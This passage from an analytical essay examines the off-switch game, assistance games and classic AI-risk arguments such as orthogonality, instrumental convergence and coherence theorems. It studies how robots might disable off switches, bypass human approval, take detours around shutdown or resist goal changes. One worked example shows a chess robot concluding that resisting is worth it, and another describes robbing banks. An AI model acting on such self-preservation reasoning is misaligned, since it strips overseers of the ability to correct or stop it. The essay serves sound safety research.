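| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose it and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the human will press the switch only when the action is bad, and in that case being off is also better under the robot's objective. Waiting gains 4 over acting at once, which is the chance that the action is bad times the harm it would do (0.4 × 10). This gain is the value of information, as in the earlier example of the monkey thumping the box.

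If the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9. If it is completely sure, both are worth 10, so it gains nothing by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human is rational, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The result depends on the switch reflecting what the human wants. If lightning cut the robot's power half the time, regardless of the action's value, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act. The result also assumes that waiting has no penalty. In the example, the robot would stop asking if each question lowered the payoff by more than 4.

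### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

which is better than acting only if e is less than 0.4. That is also the robot's chance of being wrong if it acts. When a good action helps as much as a bad one harms, a robot that leans towards acting should wait only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 95% sure needs a human who errs less than one time in twenty, and one that is completely sure won't wait for anybody who ever errs.

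Sometimes this is what we want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. They also analyse a human who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

σ² × s − |μ| × c

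where s measures how steeply the human's chance of approving rises with the action's true value, and c is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what overruling would cost if the human did it at random.

Later work extended these results. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's rationality is limited, a robot without uncertainty will disable its switch.

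Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that robots become less useful when designers make them very uncertain. Their simulated robot helped the human most when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence justified. More uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to wait but led to worse choices, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

The robot may also misunderstand a human who makes no mistakes. Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) uses Russell's example of Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. In one version, Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. Booking at once is better if Rob mishears yes as no, or no as yes, more than about once in 80 times.

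Neth also doubts that a robot will always choose to learn. The proof that free information never hurts assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcome, and an agent that follows one may refuse free information because it could be misleading. And exact updating takes so much computation that a sensible machine should assign some probability to updating wrongly.

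### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, another team that included Russell, dropped this assumption. In their example, an assistant has some code that will delete files on a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is the old type or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely:

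| | Old code | New code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational person for that person's benefit.

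Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information or the assistant less does not always fix this, because either change can make the assistant ask less often. This is no problem if all we want from an off switch is good outcomes, but it is a serious one if we want a safeguard in case the assistant's calculations are wrong, because the assistant uses those same calculations to decide when to ask.

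### When the prior is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, makes this objection precise with an example. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for assistance games. A robot chooses between two routes. The safe one is worth 1. The other is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it values the second route at either 2 or 54.

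The faulty robot prefers the second route under both of the possibilities it considers, so nothing the human says can change its choice. The human loses 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the gains in the other cases can offset. An off switch partway along the second route doesn't help, because the robot understands that the human wants it to stop but calculates that carrying on is better for the human.

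Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down when told to. The human can now order the safe route and press the switch if the robot goes the other way, which has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if a detour avoids the place where the switch works, the faulty robot takes it. A large reward for shutting down makes the healthy robots shut down too. If the reward exactly matches what the robot expects to lose by shutting down, the robot is indifferent, so even a tiny benefit from the detour is enough to make it go that way.

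Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem is correct, but it assumes that the robot has sound beliefs about what people want, and an off switch is most useful when something like that has gone wrong. Carey would rather rely on one small module that engineers can check than on an entire prior and reward function. That seems right for a last resort, though his own detours show that a hard-coded switch isn't enough if the rest of the robot undermines it.

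### When the robot has learned enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raise a related objection, which they call the problem of fully updated deference. A robot defers because the human knows something it doesn't. But it can also learn by watching the human, and once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. Suppose the robot in the off-switch game watches the human until it is 99.9% sure that its action is good. The robot then gains only 0.01 by waiting, and if the human errs one time in a hundred, waiting is worse than acting.

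*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. It could learn the colour by watching people, but nothing it saw would make it reconsider making paperclips.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged part of this. In their game, the robot can learn about the human's preferences only from whether the human presses the switch. With another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

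A defender can reply that if the robot's prior was sound, the robot stops deferring only when it is almost certain to do what the human would have chosen, so the human loses very little. The danger comes from a robot that becomes certain of something false, which is Carey's problem. But Yudkowsky's objection makes that problem harder, because the uncertainty that was supposed to protect us from the robot's mistakes disappears as the robot learns.

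### Should machines question what we want?

Wright and Sparks accept Russell's criticism of the standard model but think he should have gone further. What people want isn't always good, as Russell recognises. If people want something pointless, a machine that gets it for them efficiently counts as intelligent on his account. Wright and Sparks want machines that respond to reasons for having one end rather than another. Such a machine would be uncertain about its ends for the same reason a thoughtful person is, so designers wouldn't have to add the uncertainty separately for safety.

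*The Specification Trap* (2025) similarly objects that assistance games treat facts about what people do as if they settled what a machine ought to do. It also argues that uncertainty about *which* utility function a person has is different from uncertainty about whether the person has one. An assistance game allows only the first kind, so the system still optimises against a fixed model of human preferences.

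These are good objections to the claim that acting well is only a matter of satisfying preferences, but they are less convincing as safety proposals. A machine that judged our ends for itself might judge them better than we do. If it judged them worse, we would want to switch it off, but it would also judge for itself whether we should.

### Assistance games since 2025

For years, researchers had solved only tiny assistance games, with around ten possible goals, because planning under uncertainty about the goal takes so much computation. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, built a much larger one in *AssistanceZero* (2025). In it, an assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the design, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. Both get a point for each correct block either places or removes, and lose one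 for each mistake.

A standard model-free method failed because most of the assistant's blocks were wrong early in training, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero, which extends AlphaZero, uses a neural network to predict the design and the person's next action, and a separate search that uses these predictions to choose what to do. With a simulated person, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and reduced the number of actions the person took from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for the human expert. When the assistant made the walls too tall and the person broke one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

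Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models the same way, with chat messages as actions and the user's task as the hidden goal. A coding assistant, for instance, could be rewarded for passing tests that the simulated user can't see. It would then have a reason to look for bugs the user hadn't noticed and to ask questions when the request was unclear.

Even a small assistance game can leave a person unable to correct the robot. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two Tetris shapes, one of which is an L. Two blocks are in place, one on top of the other. If the person wants the L, the next block can go equally well on the side or on top, but the other shape needs it on the side.

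Suppose the person wants the other shape, but the robot starts with a probability of only 0.3 for it. The person puts a block on the side. Someone building the L would do this half the time, so the robot's probability for the other shape rises to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46

This is still below one half, so the robot completes the L. If the person had put the block on top, the robot would have given the L an even higher probability, so it builds the wrong thing whatever the person does.

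Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a robot that treats actions as messages. It reasons that someone who wanted the L would have made this clear by putting the block on top, so a block on the side must mean the other shape. They prove that one round of this reasoning is enough whenever each goal has an action that can distinguish it from the others. Critics of such robots worry that people may not choose their actions in order to communicate. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that this robot still responds more to what people do than one that takes every action literally.

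People's preferences also change over time. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated game between a human and an assistant, in which the human's preferences may differ from round to round. But the sequence of preferences must be fixed before play begins, so the assistant can't affect them. Russell worries about cases where this is false, such as social media algorithms that change people's preferences in ways that make them easier to satisfy.

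### What Russell drops and what he keeps

Russell's proposal keeps more of the fixed-objective picture than one might expect. He rejects the assumption that the machine knows its objective, but that assumption isn't one of the five features.

The first principle still gives the machine a single objective. When people want different things, someone has to decide how to combine their preferences, and Russell lists this among the open problems. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) departs further from the standard model by arguing that a safe machine also needs preferences that leave some options unranked.

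The objective also never changes. The robot updates its estimate of θ with everything the human does, but it always aims to satisfy the human's preferences, whatever they are. The objective is open-ended too, because people can have preferences about anything in the world and the robot never finishes satisfying them.

Russell weakens the separation between the robot's objective and its beliefs about the world. The reward formula is still separate from the rules for how the world changes, but the robot's information about θ is now part of its beliefs about the world, particularly about the person in front of it. Nobody can redirect the delivery robot by typing in a new address, because the robot would treat the address as one more piece of evidence about what the customer wants.

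The objective still determines everything the robot does. The robot lets people switch it off only when it calculates that this serves their preferences. Carey's hard-coded switch would limit the objective's control over the robot, much as the bumper switch does on the delivery robot.

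## Which features of these designs did early AI-risk arguments use?

The warning in Russell's *Human Compatible* about giving a machine the wrong objective was already about sixty years old when the book came out. By then many people had argued that advanced machines could be dangerous, but they had very different machines in mind, and the oldest arguments depend on almost none of the five features.

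### A checkers player and a neural network

In December 1959 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had named cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), lectured on the risks of automation. The printed version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), takes its main example from IBM's learning checkers programs. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, such a program could beat its programmer. He said von Neumann and Morgenstern's game theory didn't really describe these machines, which relied on incomplete evaluations, as good human players do.

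Wiener worried that machines like this would act faster than people could understand them. If an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, unsold bottles may bankrupt him before he learns he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned to fight from war games might win on points at the cost of national survival, if the rules of the game didn't match what the country wanted. He wrote that people who can't interfere with a machine once it starts "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really want.

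A wrong purpose and a fast machine are enough for this argument. The factory doesn't resist its owner, who finds out too late. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* notes that the lecture overlaps strongly with later discussions of AI risk, but the overlap is in the warning about purposes, not the kind of machine.

The statistician I. J. Good made an argument that depends only on a machine's ability. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, a process Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people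 needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Of the machines in these arguments, Good's is the most like a modern language model. He thought it would probably contain a huge artificial neural network, learn from positive and negative reinforcement much as a child does, and be very good at ordinary language. He didn't expect it to be a planner. He mentions maximising expected utility only as a principle of rationality, and adds that one must also account for the time and effort that thinking takes.

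### A goal system that can be mistaken

Yudkowsky's early book on AI safety, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), has much more to do with the designs. It imagines a planet where two parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want to minimise accidents, but one believes driving on the right does this and the other believes driving on the left does. A perfectly friendly traffic controller would share their wish and choose whichever side actually led to fewer accidents. The example separates the objective from the world model. The book also treats the goal system as something to design in its own right. According to a summary also titled *Creating Friendly AI*, it covers goal systems "rather than the intelligence architecture or goal content".

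Yudkowsky thought an unchanging goal was a flaw that AI designers should avoid. In a mailing-list message, *Re: AI:This is how we do it*, he feared that ordinary goals would be "automatically, eternally, and absolutely stable", even when people could see that the goals were stupid or wrong. An ordinary goal system evaluates proposed changes by its current goals, so it rates almost any change as bad. His remedy was for the AI to treat its current goals as a probabilistic approximation of something else, so that a goal could be mistaken in the way a belief can. Assistance games later formalized a similar idea, and Yudkowsky became one of their critics.

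He also thought it cautious to assume that nobody could forcibly constrain an advanced AI, so designers shouldn't count on a bumper switch that the objective doesn't control.

### The paperclip machine

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced his paperclip example in a 2003 essay, which he republished as *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* (2006). He argues that the designers of a superintelligence would specify its original motivations, and that it would be crucial to make these friendly to people because the superintelligence might become too powerful to stop. In the example, a superintelligence whose top goal is making paperclips turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories.

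The paperclip example needs nearly every feature of the fixed-objective picture. The machine must have a single goal, since a second goal of leaving people alone would compete with making paperclips. That goal has to control what the machine does and stay the same while the factories spread. It also has to be open-ended, because a machine that only needed to fill one box could stop once the box was full. The goal doesn't have to be separate from the world model, although that would make it easier for designers to specify. The machine would do just as much damage if the goal were spread through all its parts.

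### Any goal with any level of intelligence

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave names to two arguments that people still use. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal the agent pursues for its own sake. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence, in the sense that matters here, is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.
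2. A search for the best plan can serve any goal. (This is the premise that matches the designs.)
3. So for almost any goal, there could be a highly intelligent agent that has it.

STRIPS accepted any goal formula written in its language, so it easily illustrates the orthogonality thesis. But Bostrom doesn't base the thesis on any particular program. He compares it to Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate action without a desire, then argues that it would hold even if Hume were wrong. Even if some beliefs do motivate people by themselves, an agent could have a desire strong enough to override them, or could be intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

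Bostrom chose the word "intelligence" over "rationality" for a similar reason. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this was irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning.

The comparison with people can also mislead us about an AI's motives. Bostrom quotes a passage from a 2008 chapter by Yudkowsky about old science fiction magazine covers that showed monstrous aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists seem to have assumed that a giant insect would find a woman attractive because they did. There is even less reason to expect human motives in an AI than in an alien, since evolution didn't produce the AI.

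Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) is the text that relies most openly on these designs. Armstrong points out that AIXI works with any reward signal. He adds that if designers write a utility function into an agent, the orthogonality thesis is "trivially true", since they can replace that function with another.

Armstrong's appeal to AIXI is weaker than it looks. He pairs each measurable goal with a signal that rewards the agent for achieving it, and sets aside the difficulties of measurement. But an agent rewarded for delivering parcels may not aim to deliver them, as in the case of the AIXI robot and the green button.

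Armstrong accepts that neural networks and people have no separate utility function, so he offers other arguments for them:

- People's goals already vary enormously, from those of saints to those of serial killers. If we could build an AI as capable as a person, we could presumably give it any goal that some person has had.
- Someone with a gun to their head will work hard at almost anything the gunman wants, and is no less intelligent for it. One program could contain both the threat and the worker.
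- Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that for some goals, even a highly motivated society with a million years and huge resources couldn't build an efficient system that had them.

He also quotes an online commentator, who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

Together these make a strong case that intelligent agents with strange goals are possible. The case doesn't depend on the goal being a separate part of the system. If DeepMind had trained AlphaZero from the start to get itself checkmated, it would presumably have become very good at that, even though nobody can swap the goal inside the finished network. But the thesis doesn't establish which goals an AI will probably have. Armstrong says that a real team, using particular methods, will probably aim at a narrow part of the space of goals. He thinks the thesis is mainly a warning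 to that team that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals.

### Reasons to survive, gain resources and keep the same goal

Bostrom's other argument is that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis and credits the idea to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whose paper "The Basic AI Drives" appeared in 2008. In the abstract, on the web page *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), Omohundro calls these aims "drives" because they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom dislikes the word, noting that people have no drive to fill in tax returns even though doing so helps them with most of the other things they want.

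Here is a version of the argument that covers both writers:

1. An agent has a final goal that concerns the future.
2. It predicts the results of its options and takes the one that scores best by its present goal. (This is the premise that matches the designs.)
3. For most such goals, the predicted results are better if the agent keeps running, has more resources and keeps the goal it has.
4. So the agent has a reason to avoid being switched off, to gain resources and to resist changes to its goal.

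Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. Chess books and tutors cost money, so it has a reason to get money, even by robbing banks. Its utility function doesn't penalize murder. It will resist attempts to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

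To illustrate the resistance with invented numbers, suppose the robot wins 1,000 games of chess a year. With the new goal, which counts a win at chess or checkers as 1, it would split its time and win 500 games of chess and 700 of checkers.

| | Chess wins | Checkers wins | Score by the present goal | Score by the proposed goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the present goal | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
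| Accept the change | 500 | 700 | 500 | 1,200 |

Accepting is better under the proposed goal. But the robot chooses before the change, while it still has its present goal, so it compares 1,000 with 500. Once somebody had changed the goal, the robot would compare 1,200 with 1,000 and resist changing back.

The robot would put up with quite a lot of trouble to avoid the change. Say that resisting takes up a tenth of the year and works nine times out of ten. If it works, the robot wins 900 games of chess, and if it fails, it wins 450. The expected score is

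0.9 × 900 + 0.1 × 450 = 855

which is much better than 500. Resisting is worth it whenever the chance of success is above one in nine.

Other reasons can outweigh this one. If refusing gave the robot a 60% chance of being unplugged straight away, refusing would be worth 0.4 × 1,000 = 400, and the robot would accept checkers. Omohundro makes the same point about defeated military systems, which would rather keep some of their goals than be destroyed. Bostrom adds that an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others check that it had, so that they would be willing to deal with it. People also change their own goals on purpose, as when someone decides to have a child, expecting to come to care about the child in a way they don't yet.

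The goal must also extend far enough into the future. If the robot's goal is to win the game it is playing now, and the change is due tomorrow, the change won't affect its score, so it has no reason to resist. Bostrom limits his argument for self-preservation to agents whose goals extend some way into the future.

### Which features does the robot start with?

Omohundro doesn't assume that the agent's goal is separate from the rest of its program, or even written down. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk he gave in 2008, he says it doesn't matter whether the system is a neural network, a theorem prover or something else. Its goals may start out buried in a complicated algorithm. But if the system can change its own program, it might accidentally alter its goals, and then it would work against its present ones for the rest of its existence. To prevent this, it has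 to work out what its goals are and state them clearly.

If it has several goals, it must also decide how to weigh them against each other, and Omohundro thinks it will end up with a single utility function. He cites the expected utility theorem and argues that a self-improving system would remove every inconsistency, such as circular preferences, that could waste its resources. (Whether consistency really forces an agent to maximise is a question of its own.)

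In Omohundro's argument, then, the agent's own actions make its objective separate, single and unchanging, so he doesn't need to assume those features at the start. He does need to assume that the agent already chooses actions by predicting their results, including the results of changing itself. None of the working programs described so far could do this. STRIPS had no statements about its own goal formula, and a Q-learner would do nothing to prevent edits to its table because it makes no predictions about its future self.

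Omohundro's argument also depends on the objective controlling everything the agent does. He considers a system with a built-in revulsion to changing its own code, and argues that it would treat the revulsion as a problem to solve, perhaps by building another machine to do the modified computation. That is reasonable if the planning part controls everything else. But if the revulsion also affected which plans the system considered, the system might never look for a way around it.

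*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a piece by Responsible Intelligent Systems, objects to the chess robot example. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space the program searches, so more computing power can't make it start looking for moves outside chess. This is right about programs like Shannon's, which had no way to represent being unplugged.

But Omohundro's robot differs from Shannon's chess program in more than computing power. Its goal covers all the games it will ever play, while Shannon's program only tried to win one, and its world model includes money, people and electricity. The example sounds surprising because chess is harmless, but the danger comes from those additions. The objection therefore works against anyone who expects a chess engine to turn into Omohundro's robot, but has much less force when applied to an agent built to operate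 in the world.

### Where "open-ended" comes from

The wording of some of these goals makes them open-ended, with no point at which they are finished. Omohundro's robot aims to win "as many games of chess as possible", and Bostrom mentions an AI whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible in the part of the universe it can affect.

In a footnote, Bostrom considers a goal that does seem to have one, making 32 paperclips. An agent that maximises expected utility is then in the same position as the delivery robot whose checks carry no penalty. It can't be quite certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specifications, so it keeps checking and may gather more resources for further checks.

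A limited goal therefore becomes open-ended when the agent maximises the chance of achieving it. As in the parcel example, a threshold for success or a penalty for each check would give the agent a stopping point again.

Bostrom makes a similar argument about space. A superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could still use matter from elsewhere to build computers that improve its plans, or defences that protect the planet. The benefits would get smaller and smaller, but so would the resources needed to expand further. Once it could launch a probe that copied itself, a single launch might be enough to colonise a large part of the universe. Caring less about the distant future wouldn't stop the expansion either, because the superintelligence would now give little weight to both the resources and the benefits of a launch in a hundred million years.

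Bostrom limits these conclusions to an agent with very advanced technology and no serious rivals. An agent that found resources hard to collect might decide not to collect them. The argument also assumes that the utility function gives no weight to whatever the expansion destroys.

An AI may be dangerous even if its goal can be finished. Yudkowsky's 2001 book mentions the story of an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and turns the solar system into computers to do it. A proof would finish the task, but a test for a correct proof doesn't restrict how the AI finds one. Yudkowsky thought the story was less worrying than it sounds, because everyone who hears it recognizes that this would be unfriendly, and an AI that fully understood how people make that judgement might avoid it.

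### Tools, services and a scientist

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that Yudkowsky's institute had neglected the difference between an agent and a tool. Google Maps works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who is free to ignore it. A tool version of the delivery robot would print the route to room 214 for someone else to follow. It would have a world model, a search and a goal for each question, but the goal would determine only what it printed. Karnofsky thought that very advanced AI could work this way too.

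In his defence of the orthogonality thesis, Armstrong describes an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions accurately. Someone could connect it to a less intelligent AI with any goal. That AI would ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to and take the one that best served its goal, so the combined system would be a superintelligent agent. Armstrong used this to show that intelligence can go with any goal, but it also shows that turning a tool into an agent takes little work. It doesn't show that an unconnected oracle would resist being switched off.

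K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, had praised *Creating Friendly AI* when it came out. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argued that advanced AI needn't be a single agent. It could be a large collection of services that each do a limited task, such as developing new services, and then stop. Together they could do everything a superintelligent agent could. The collection needn't have a single objective, and none of its parts needs an open-ended one. This design has much the same weakness as tools, since somebody could write a program that calls on all the services to pursue one goal.

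The current form of the idea is the "Scientist AI", which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose as an alternative to agents in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They cite Omohundro and Bostrom on the dangers of agents, and observe that leading companies are now building agents meant to handle almost any task. The Scientist AI combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts track their uncertainty.

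Bengio and colleagues take seriously the worry that an agent could emerge inside their proposed Scientist AI. A forecast can affect what it predicts, so a system could in principle steer events through its forecasts. If it announces that a candidate will lose an election, for instance, some of the candidate's supporters may not bother to vote. The researchers would therefore ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no effect. They would also train it on an objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the real world. Because that objective has only one best solution, they expect extra computing power to make the system more accurate and safer, whereas they think it makes today's systems more prone to deception.

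They also expect that people will build agents anyway, so they want a Scientist AI to act as a guardrail. Suppose an agent that runs an office network proposes deleting some old backups, and the Scientist AI estimates a 2% chance of serious harm. If the company accepts no more than 0.1%, the guardrail blocks the deletion. The guardrail controls some of what the agent does from outside the agent's objective, as the bumper switch does for the delivery robot.

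This kind of guardrail answers Armstrong better than Karnofsky did, because it lets people use the oracle to make agents safer. But Armstrong's construction also works on a Scientist AI. Someone could ask how likely a goal is to be achieved after each possible action, then take the action with the highest probability. Bengio and colleagues mostly guard against a system that becomes an agent by itself, and they acknowledge that some people may want to deploy dangerous agents deliberately.

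### Features against arguments

In this table, "yes" means the argument fails without the feature, and "a conclusion" means the argument is meant to show that an agent would acquire the feature.

| Argument | Separate | Single | Unchanging | In command | Open-ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wiener: a wrong purpose in a fast machine | No | No | No | Until people step in | No |
| Good: the intelligence explosion | No | No | No | No | No |
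| Yudkowsky (2001): designing a goal system | Yes | No | A fault to remove | Assumed, as a precaution | No |
| Bostrom: the paperclip machine | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bostrom and Armstrong: any goal with any intelligence | Helps, but not essential | No | No | No | No |
| Omohundro and Bostrom: reasons to survive, gain resources and keep the same goal | A conclusion, for Omohundro | A conclusion, for Omohundro | A conclusion | Yes | Only for unlimited resources |

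## Do consistency arguments show that advanced AI must maximise a utility function?

Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to end up with a single utility function, because inconsistent preferences would make it waste resources. Yudkowsky later developed the same argument. The standard example of this waste is a money pump, a series of trades that each look good to the agent but together leave it worse off.

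Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will always pay 1 to swap an item for one it prefers. It starts with A and 100 in cash.

| Offer | Why the agent accepts | It now has | Cash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C in exchange for A | It prefers C to A | C | 99 |
| B in exchange for C | It prefers B to C | B | 98 |
| A in exchange for B | It prefers A to B | A | 97 |

The agent is back where it began but 3 poorer, and it will accept the same offers again. After 33 rounds it has 1 left. No utility function over A, B and C fits its choices, since u(A) would have to be greater than u(B), u(B) greater than u(C), and u(C) greater than u(A).

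Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs the full argument roughly like this:

1. If an agent's preferences break any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, somebody can offer it a series of trades that guarantees a loss.
2. Advanced AI systems won't be open to this, because developers will put a great deal of work into making them capable.
3. So their preferences will satisfy the axioms, and they will behave as if they maximised expected utility.

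Bales thinks step 1 fails for continuity, the axiom that, given three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose a delivery robot would rather leave a parcel undelivered than accept any risk of injuring somebody, however small. It would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of injury, or a risk of one in a trillion. This may be a poor use of money, but each penny buys a lower risk of injury, so the robot has no guaranteed loss. Bales considers this gap fairly minor, since we could just assume continuity to keep the model simple. The other objections are more serious.

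### Any behaviour maximises something

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the conclusion is empty, because any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function is defined over complete histories, as Levine's u(τ) is, instead of over things like A, B and C. For example, the agent that paid 3 to end up where it began maximises a function that assigns 1 to the history in which it makes exactly those three trades and 0 to every other history.

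Bales does the same with a less contrived function. An agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. We can say that the agent wanted a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. In the same way, we can describe a robot that drives in circles round the lobby as maximising a function that gives points for driving in circles.

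We can therefore learn something from the conclusion only if we limit which utility functions an AI might have. If utility depends only on the agent's final goods and cash, the victim of the money pump isn't maximising utility. But that restriction is an assumption about what the agent cares about, and it doesn't follow from consistency. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, broadly agreed with Shah, though he thought the issue was more complicated and later lost confidence in the two definitions he had used.

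Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that consistency depends on the preferences an agent actually has, however we might describe its behaviour. Suppose two people make the same three trades, paying 3 in total. One is a collector who wants to have owned each item at some point, so she is happy with what she paid. The other cares only about what she ends up with, so by her own standards she has wasted the money. Only the second has a reason to change. An AI that cared about outcomes would be in her position, so inconsistency would give it a reason to become more goal-directed, meaning that it would consistently act to make certain outcomes more likely.

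This is a good reply, but the money pump doesn't determine which of her three preferences the second person has to give up. If she stops preferring C to A, her ranking becomes A, B, C. If she stops preferring A to B, it becomes B, C, A, and if she stops preferring B to C, it becomes C, A, B. She will maximise something in each case, but the three rankings are quite different. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, an overview from the research group that published Grace's article, also accepts that consistency doesn't logically require goal-directed behaviour.

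Fernandez replies differently in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He grants that Shah's argument is technically sound, but thinks that if it is *useful* to model a system as a maximiser, its behaviour will look goal-directed. A function that gives 1 to exactly what the robot does is as long as a full record of its behaviour, so it can't help anyone predict what the robot will do next. A function that gives one point for each parcel delivered is short, and if it predicts what the robot does in new buildings, most people would say that the robot has a goal. This explains which maximisers we should care about, but it doesn't show that advanced AI will be one of them.

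Defenders of the argument can also appeal to training. If developers grade an AI on results, such as whether its code passes the tests, training will probably weed out systems that make circular trades. But that is a claim about what developers reward. Shah accepts claims of this kind. In the discussion below Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he wrote that there are plausible arguments for expecting AI to be goal-directed, but that they don't rest on consistency.

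### Gaps in preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to step 1 on different grounds. Writers on AI risk often mention "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent will sometimes pick a strategy that is worse by its own standards unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found none that proves this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage are not about exploitation. The complete class theorem, a result from statistics, is about strategies that are worse than others, but it assumes that the agent already has a complete and transitive ranking.

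Thornley doubts the completeness axiom. Suppose someone has no preference between two pots of $10. Adding a dollar to one pot will make them prefer it, which shows that they were indifferent. Now suppose they have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If we add a dollar to the egg, they may still have no preference. He calls this lack of preference a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps violates completeness, even though it can always choose when it has to.

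Gaps in preferences can also be exploited by a money pump. The owner of the egg swaps it for the album, since she doesn't prefer either. Then someone offers her the egg back for the album plus a dollar, and she accepts, because the extra dollar isn't enough to make her prefer one side of the trade. She now has the egg again and is a dollar poorer.

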